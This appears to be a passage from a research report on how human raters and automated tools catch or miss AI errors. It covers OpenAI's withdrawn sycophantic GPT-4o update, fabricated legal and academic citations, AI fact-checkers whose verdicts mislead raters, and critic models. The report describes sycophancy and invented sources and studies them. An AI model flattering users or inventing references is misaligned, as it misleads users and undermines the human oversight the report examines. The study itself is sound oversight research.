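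The prover trained in the game to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be right, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver trains only to be right. The translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. In training, the translator earns a positive reward for a convincing rewrite only if that answer is right.

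| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of the test cases, so it lost almost no accuracy. Its rewrites generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. However, Kim and Lee used small, older models, including Llama-2-7B, and did not test whether people could check the rewrites more easily. Even a rewrite that lets a rater check the mathematics could leave out a hint that the solver relied on.

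## What slips past people in working use

Laboratory studies usually test whether raters catch a defect that the researchers chose in advance. In everyday use, the defect may be one that nobody thought to test for, and the people who overlook it may be professionals whose reputations depend on the result. But records of everyday use include only the failures that someone eventually noticed.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

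On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and gives no supporting measurements.

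Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a type of test in which it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no release test for it. It gave more weight to the users' favourable response than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

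A single comparison is a poor way to detect this kind of defect. Suppose the old version praises 60% of bad business ideas and the new one praises 90%. Even if a user knew both rates, getting praise for one bad idea would raise the chance that she is talking to the new version only from 50% to 60%. Getting praise for ten out of ten bad ideas would raise it to 98%, but few users submit ten ideas that they know to be bad, and praise for a good idea doesn't help them tell the versions apart.

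The expert testers talked to the same model at length, so they had a better chance of noticing a pattern. But OpenAI does not say how many of them objected or whether they had made similar remarks about earlier updates. If testers find something slightly off in every new model, their remarks are weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. The A/B test also can't distinguish users who missed the flattery from users who noticed and enjoyed it. In the sycophancy experiments described earlier, people rated a very agreeable assistant about as highly as an ordinary one, so the test's favourable result is not surprising.

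OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, watched usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback played a part in both the release and the withdrawal. OpenAI does not explain what changed between the two, but after the release far more people were using the model, and they could compare their answers with each other's.

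In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality even when A/B tests look good.

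### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers who use chatbots for research sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of court decisions about such material. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI.

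Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives an early count from the database, and Haber's law journal article (2026) gives a later one. The third figure below comes from the database's own page. The latest figure comes from the AI vendor Vaquill, which counts 1,492 of the cases in the United States.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
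|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 1 March 2026 | 979 | 4.3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 6.2 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list has tripled in just over nine months, but it can't show how often lawyers miss invented citations. Let F be the number of draft filings that contain them, c the share that the authors catch before filing, and d the share of the rest that end up in the database. Then

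cases listed = F × (1 − c) × d

If d, the share of missed faulty drafts that end up listed, is one half, 2,000 listed cases could come from 200,000 faulty drafts of which users caught 98%, or from 5,000 of which they caught 20%. The growth since December could come from more people using chatbots, users checking less, or judges and opposing lawyers becoming more alert.

The database also includes people who represent themselves, and they may not know how to look up a case. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, therefore counted only lawyers.

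Courts probably expose more of these errors than most workplaces, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations. In a 2023 injury claim against the airline Avianca, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The lawyers said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, but the judge found that they had consciously avoided the truth and fined them and their firm $5,000.

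People still need to check the output of specialised research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and co-authors, which found that leading legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

### Invented references and quotations in print

Conference reviewers also let invented references through. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its program flagged references that it could not find online or in academic databases, and its staff checked each one. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report 100 invented references. These were in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and three to five experts had reviewed each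 one, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but it published the references so that others can check them. Academic researchers have also found the problem elsewhere. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers, including workshop papers, from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of these were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education. A conservative manual check of 464 suspicious references confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of the collection. At the SIGCSE TS conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

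The references often look right to someone who knows the field. One in the computing education papers had the title and venue of a real publication but credited it to the wrong people, all prominent researchers in the field. A reviewer who recognizes the names may be less likely to look the reference up. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes other common patterns, such as slightly altered titles and first names guessed from initials.

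*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a statement from the NeurIPS board saying that it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. This was one of the reviewers' many duties. It is unclear how many invented references they caught, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. They would have stopped about 90% of the affected papers if they had caught invented references in 500 papers that the conference then rejected, but fewer than 10% if they had caught them in only five.

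GPTZero also found at least 50 invented references in papers still under review for the ICLR 2026 conference. That sample is more useful for measuring detection because it includes papers that reviewers may reject. Someone could read the reviews and count how many mention the invented references.

Evidence on false quotations is thinner. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that the New York Times had found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. It also mentioned a reporter covering AI who lost his job over a story with quotations an AI had made up. Both writers knew AI well, but two cases don't show how common the problem is. Quotations are also harder for readers to check than references, since they may come from an unpublished interview that only the writer and the speaker could confirm.

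### Inattention or inability

Someone who passes on an invented reference may have been unable to detect it or may never have checked. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, March 2026), a paper on why service workers fail to check AI output, claims that people check less when they don't feel accountable for checking. Axios summarises the finding more broadly, as nobody paying attention to the errors.

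Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in total. In the first, participants acted as employees of a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. They had the shop's correct details, but one post wrongly said the shop was open around the clock and another wrongly promised free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they had to check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at the posts.

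Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to check. More complacent participants were more likely to accept the two false posts but no more likely to accept the two correct ones. This suggests that complacency made them worse at telling true from false, rather than just more willing to accept everything.

Finding these errors took no special skill, since participants only had to compare a post with the details they had been given. In a second experiment, with 160 retail workers, neither work experience nor readiness to use AI was significantly related to complacency. Inattention therefore explains the misses in these tasks better than inability does. But the tasks were too easy to show how often inability matters at work. A lawyer without access to a case database, or a reviewer who would need a week to rerun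 an analysis, may miss an error despite trying to find it.

The effects were also small. In the first three experiments, the instructions changed how accountable participants felt by 0.4 to 2.8 points on average. The paper's coefficients imply that a change of this size, acting through complacency, would raise a 50% chance of accepting a false text to 52% to 57%. The main analysis also relied on how accountable participants said they felt rather than on the instructions they were randomly assigned, and people who feel less accountable may be less careful for other reasons.

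The later experiments looked at working conditions. Feeling unaccountable had the strongest effect on complacency when participants had both a complicated procedure to follow and several urgent tasks. In another experiment, complacent participants were more prone to rely on faulty output if their employer judged them on following procedure, but not if it judged them on results. An employer who just adds an "AI output checked" checkbox may therefore gain little. However, participants were imagining these jobs and faced no consequences for being wrong.

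Accountability alone is not enough to make people catch AI errors. Lawyers answer to the court for what they file, and some still submit invented cases. Accountability may also weaken when people can blame the AI. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports research in which workers were more likely to blame AI systems for mistakes when the company presented those systems as employees.

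### Researchers judging work on their own questions

People who know a problem well can be much harder to impress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, without access to the papers themselves. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate computing time for experiments to write its own paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for NeurIPS. One gave a score of 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other gave 1 ("strong reject").

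The second paper was about predicting when a model for tabular data will become less accurate on new data. The agent tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer knew from experience that these signals fail, and so believed the results but rejected the general conclusion. The agent had also proposed an alternative method, which the reviewer recognised as either a copy of one earlier paper's method or part of another's. The reviewer also knew that a rival method's code was public, and asked why the agent had written its own version to compare against.

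The first paper was about controlling language models' personality traits. The agent had failed to produce a harmful behaviour, and the reviewer, who knew from experience that this behaviour is difficult to elicit, blamed the failure largely on the agent's small training datasets. Someone without this experience might have taken the failure for a real finding.

Many of the other criticisms needed no inside knowledge. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and one complained that the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper made the same complaint. For the other paper, it pointed out that six failed signals don't prove that none could work. But the AI reviews listed these serious faults among many minor ones, and most ended in a "weak reject". The human reviewers were better at judging which faults were fatal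 and at naming the earlier work the agent had repeated.

Ordinary peer reviewers have accepted some AI-written papers, including one at a workshop of ICLR 2025. But developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. The original researchers had spent months on the question, whereas a conference reviewer may have only a few hours.

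The reviewers in this study knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Their decision was also easy, because both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and had weaknesses that an AI reviewer could find. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented or misrepresented results in the final versions, after the main agent had caught and removed five such errors by its helper agents. So the study does not show whether the reviewers would have noticed a false result in a well-written paper, which would be a much harder test of their inside knowledge.

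## Help from evidence, verdicts and automated checkers

Few raters know a subject as well as the researchers who reviewed the agents' papers. An employer can help them by providing sources to read, showing them an AI's verdict, or having software do some of the checking. But a rater who trusts this help may repeat its mistakes.

### An AI fact-checker

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check each sentence in five steps:

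1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations.
4. It explains what the quotations imply for each claim.
5. It judges each claim and then the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

In one example, the checker splits a statement about strawberries and vitamin C into the claim that strawberries contain the vitamin and the claim that the amount is a large part of what a person needs. It finds that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, so it rates both claims accurate.

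The checker goes through these steps 50 times for each sentence. A program discards the runs that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average. The most common verdict becomes the checker's answer, and the share of valid runs with that verdict is its confidence. If the verdict is "accurate" in 27 of 30 valid runs, the confidence is 90%. The confidence can't fall below 50%, because in practice the checker used only two verdicts.

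Sentences with higher confidence were more often judged correctly. But agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If many websites repeat the same myth, the model may find and accept it in all 50 runs. According to *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of an answer, consistency-based measures show the least uncertainty in these cases.

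### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first wave of the study, 475 crowdworkers rated the sentences without help. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of the raters, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix. A majority vote of five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but these raters tended to get the same sentences wrong.

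The AI's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences, and on these the majority vote did better than the AI. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

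Using the AI's verdict when its confidence is above 62% and the majority vote otherwise gives 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 correct verdicts, or 89.3%. In general,

gain over the AI alone = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. People can therefore improve the result even if the AI is better overall, as long as they are better on the sentences they receive. Sending them more sentences helps only until they start receiving ones on which the AI is better.

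Routing does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. No person sees these sentences, so even perfect raters on the other 280 would raise overall accuracy only to 93.5%. An employer would also have to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts to find out how many are wrong.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. Routing also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether people caught false sentences the AI had accepted or cleared true ones it had rejected.

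### Why quotations helped and verdicts misled

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups averaging 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output. One of the nine saw AI arguments for both verdicts, a form of debate. The table shows how accurately individual raters in three of the groups judged the 280 doubtful sentences.

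| Help | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. One caption in the paper puts the unaided group at 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown.)

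Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly raised accuracy overall. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The checker had to copy its quotations word for word from the web pages, so it couldn't invent them. A quotation can also be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%, although raters who saw them took the longest. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking out the relevant lines.

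Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict together over-relied on them: they were much more accurate on sentences the AI got right and much less accurate on sentences it got wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters significantly less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, lowered accuracy on those sentences too, but not significantly. The estimates overlap too much to establish which element lowered accuracy most.

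The way Jain and colleagues chose which text to show raters may have contributed. Of the runs that reached the majority verdict, they chose the one that scored highest with a reward model trained on people's preferences. This may have selected the most persuasive explanation, including when the verdict was wrong.

The best form of help also depends on which sentences the raters receive. Compared with no help, verdicts with reasoning raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Quotations raised it by 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other sentences, verdicts with reasoning would help more than quotations wherever the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help beat quotations on sentences where the AI was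 more confident, but the AI alone was even more accurate on those sentences. Once the AI handles the easy sentences, people are left with the ones on which its verdicts are least reliable.

The evidence that quotations help is not very strong. The p value was .023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of them worked, at least one would still have a p value this low by chance up to 19% of the time.

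### How the benefit faded

To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation experiment and let everyone from the earlier experiments take part. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. When these sentences were routed to raters with quotations, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unaided raters of the first wave.

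These two figures don't isolate the effect of the quotations, because many of the later raters had already practised. In a third wave, single raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending the doubtful sentences to these raters and taking the majority verdict gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotations. Much of the two-point gain therefore probably came from experience with the task. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between waves, which would raise accuracy even if nobody had learned anything.

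In the third wave, showing raters everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, significantly lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. We would expect the same drop if they had blindly adopted the AI's verdict on 30% of these sentences. Doing so would have lowered the accuracy of the second wave's unaided raters by only 2 points, because their accuracy of 67.3% was already closer to the AI's.

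Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in any of the three groups that received the offer. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters. Some of them may have tried hard but found the AI's argument convincing.

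The checker used a 2024 model. A newer one would probably be more accurate, which could leave fewer sentences that people judge better than the checker does. Its errors may or may not be harder for raters to resist, and the third wave suggests that developers would have to test this again with each new group of raters.

### Passages against explanations

An earlier experiment gave a similar warning about explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, half of them false. Some workers saw only the claims. Others saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs, or both. (A fifth group saw arguments for both sides.)

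| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 minutes |

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so workers were almost as accurate overall with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%). Explanations took them less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, workers accepted its verdict 65% of the time, which left them right on only 35% of those claims, below the 50% expected from guessing.

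Adding the passages to the explanation did not reliably fix this. Workers given both spent as long as those given only the passages, and many said they had relied on the passages, yet they were right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong. With 16 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether this was better than the 35% for explanations alone. The pattern still matches the later DeepMind result, in which raters who had quotations as well as a verdict followed the verdict too often.

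When workers who had both the passages and an explanation rejected a wrong explanation, they mostly relied on the passages. Those who had only the explanation relied most often on a contradiction within it, about 41% of the time. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then stated in its explanation that he had. A rater can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about the man. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which dates from 2023, and a better model would contradict itself less often. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often people reject wrong explanations from current models, but more fluent explanations are unlikely to be easier to reject.

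### Links, highlights and warnings

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the separate effects of adding source links and explanations to chatbot answers, with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Explanations made people more likely to follow the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

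People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, which fits what Si and colleagues' workers reported. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers did not insert them at random, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

The result for links seems to conflict with the votes on Search Arena, where irrelevant citations won about as often as supporting ones, but the tasks were different. Kim and colleagues' participants had to find a correct answer, which gave them a reason to open the links, while Search Arena voters only had to say which answer they liked.

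Another common proposal is to show users how uncertain the model is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. The answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on individual words.

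None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest without any display. Word highlighting increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram cut the rate of link clicks from 55.7% to 31.8% and the rate of web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. Some people apparently treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One wrote that the tool already summarised all the key information.

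The highlighting was based on the probability the model assigned to each word. A word such as "large" can get a low probability just because "big" would fit equally well, and a wrong number can get a high probability. The three displays also looked quite different and used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that the level of detail caused the differences in behaviour.

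Highlighting what supports an answer can mislead people too. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some of which had highlights linking facts in the answer to facts in the question. The highlights made checking faster but also tended to make people believe an answer was correct.

A plain warning did somewhat better in one experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer questions alone, then see AI advice and answer again. The advice came with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, with the final answer left for the reader to work out, or with none of these. To see whether people followed the right advice, the researchers calculated

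reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

Someone who follows 80% of the good advice and 60% of the bad has a ratio of 1.33. If a warning lowers those figures to 60% and 45%, she follows less bad advice, but her ratio is still 1.33 and she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Roughly the same thing happened in most of the comparisons, where the changes reduced over-reliance but people also tended to ignore more good advice.

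The exception was the reminder, which significantly improved the ratio on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, but not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered the same two LSAT questions, so the benefit may depend on those questions. Bo and colleagues also expect a warning that appears on every answer to lose its effect over time, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

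### Automated checkers on planted errors

Software can also look for errors by itself and report them. Litvak tested this with the 100 errors he planted in ten psychology papers, which covered statistics, measurement, causal claims and other problems. He used an AI judge to decide whether a system's comments matched the planted errors. Single systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. The table shows six of the eleven systems.

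| System | Errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were false alarms, so the catch rates are weak evidence of skill. A system with a 71% catch rate has a d' of 1.83 if it also flags 10% of sound passages, but only 0.30 if it flags 60%. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, although GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 192 more comments than the version with reasoning and caught five fewer errors.

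False alarms also determine whether anyone can use the results. The best system made about 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched planted errors. An author who spent five minutes on each comment would need over four hours. The unmatched comments may point to genuine faults in the original papers, so anywhere from about 14% to 100% of all comments could be correct. Experts would have to judge a sample of the unmatched comments to narrow this range. Running the original papers through the same systems would also help, because a comment that appears with and without the planted error is not a response to that error.

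Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Litvak concludes that combining systems is a good way to catch more, since they often find different errors. But the eleven systems in his table made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. The errors they missed also overlapped more than chance would predict, since systems that missed errors independently would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

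The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. To create one of them, Litvak had removed from a paper the authors' disclosures about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and their statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A program that checks for a list of required statements could catch this omission, but not the deletion of a sentence that matters only in one study.

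The catch rates also depend on choices Litvak made while building the test. The systems caught his first set of errors so easily that he wrote harder ones, partly by deleting text, so a score of 71 doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would catch 71% of the errors in an ordinary paper. He checked only some of the planted errors and some of the AI judge's decisions by hand. Litvak reports that a University of Chicago group got a very similar best result, 71.6%, with errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. This makes a fluke less likely, but the errors in both tests were artificial.

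The BMJ's reviewers found at most about a third of the major errors in their test papers. That seems far worse than the software's result, but the reviewers read different papers with different errors, and an editor would not welcome a review with 51 comments. A fair comparison would give people and software the same papers and limit both to, say, their ten most serious objections.

### Marking errors one by one

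Employers can also ask raters to mark the exact words they think are wrong, instead of giving the whole answer one verdict. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty, and a rater calls the answer inaccurate because she mistakenly objects to a name in the next paragraph. She would get credit for catching the error if she gave only a verdict, but her marks would show researchers that she missed the wrong year and objected to a correct name.

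Marking also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a rater wrongly marks 5% of sound sentences, and does so independently for each one, the chance that she marks at least one sentence in a sound answer of 20 sentences is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An employer who rejected every answer with a mark in it would reject most of the good ones. Requiring two raters to mark the same sentence would reject fewer good answers but miss errors that only one rater notices. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how much two marks must overlap to count as the same error, since one rater may mark a date and another the whole sentence.

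*SpanUQ* warns that when software highlights doubtful passages, readers may assume it has checked the rest. Raters who have to find the errors themselves can't make that assumption. For *U-Lens* (2026), a tool that helps readers deal with uncertainty in long AI answers, researchers asked people to highlight anything that seemed doubtful as they read and to say why. This method can reveal which clues make readers suspicious. With gold labels for each sentence, it would also show whether those clues lead readers to actual errors.

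None of the experiments above compares marking against a single verdict on the same answers, so the effect of marking on catch rates is unknown. Marking is also unsuitable for some hidden defects. An omission has no words to mark, so raters need a separate place to report what is missing. Raters also have no particular phrase to mark when an assistant praises a business plan only because the user sounded proud of it.

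### Checking before voting

Raters could also verify claims before they choose between two answers. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that this would affect the choice, since crowdworkers who first looked for specific errors gave quality scores that followed those errors more closely. But those workers marked errors from a list rather than looking up sources, and they gave scores instead of choosing between two answers.

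Verifying every claim would take raters much more time. Si and colleagues' workers needed 2.5 minutes per claim, even with passages already in front of them. At that rate, checking two answers with ten claims each would take 50 minutes, whereas Hosking and colleagues' workers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. Raters could save time by checking only the claims on which the answers differ. If both say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, checking the year won't help a rater choose between them. Raters who don't have time to check all the differences could pick some at random, which would at least keep them from checking only the claims that already look suspicious.

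Checking a false answer online sometimes makes people more confident in it, so the employer could ask raters to save the passage they based each verdict on for a second person to review. Given the DeepMind results, it would be better to show raters quotations at this stage and reveal an AI's verdict only after they have given their own.

With the recorded verdicts, developers could also tell raters who missed a fault from those who noticed it and voted for the answer anyway, which they can't do with ordinary preference votes. But raters who have just checked ten claims are no longer typical users, so developers would still need some ordinary votes to learn what people choose when nobody asks them to check.

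## Help from critiques and opposing arguments

Raters rarely have time to check every claim, but a second AI can point out faults for them or argue for the opposite answer. This approach assumes that confirming a fault is easier than finding it. For example, a programmer may need an hour to find a bug but only a minute to confirm it once someone has pointed to the line. The second AI can also invent faults or argue persuasively for a wrong answer, so experiments have to measure both whether raters accept good criticism and whether they reject bad criticism.

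### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game.

Participants then listed every fault they could find in summaries of passages several pages long. Half worked alone, and half saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was.

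Participants found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain of 18 points has a margin of error of about 14. The people who had hidden the flaws accepted as valid 73% of the criticisms participants wrote without help and 71% of those written with it, but participants with help wrote more criticisms in total. These figures imply that valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

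Participants found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries when they had no critiques and 78% when they had them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had planted errors in these summaries, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflected real flaws and how much came from reading eight critiques.

This experiment didn't test the critic on its own, so the results don't show whether people improved on its critiques. In other tests, Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. A rater who relies on the critic's explanations would not learn about those faults.

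### CriticGPT and code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with Python, reviewed the altered code. These reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run it.

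Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know the relevant code libraries or because the bugs were hard to find.

The choice of bugs probably did not favour the AI critics. Contractors who inserted bugs were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. A second test used natural bugs that a rater had already noticed in ChatGPT's code, which favours people because it excludes every bug that rater missed. On these bugs, contractors still preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

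The models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique makes two complaints and scores 3, another makes five and scores 2, and each complaint adds k to the total. The short critique ranks higher when k is 0.1, by 3.2 to 2.5, but the long one ranks higher when k is 0.5, by 4.5 to 4. Raising k catches more bugs but also produces more false complaints, much as lowering a rater's threshold does.

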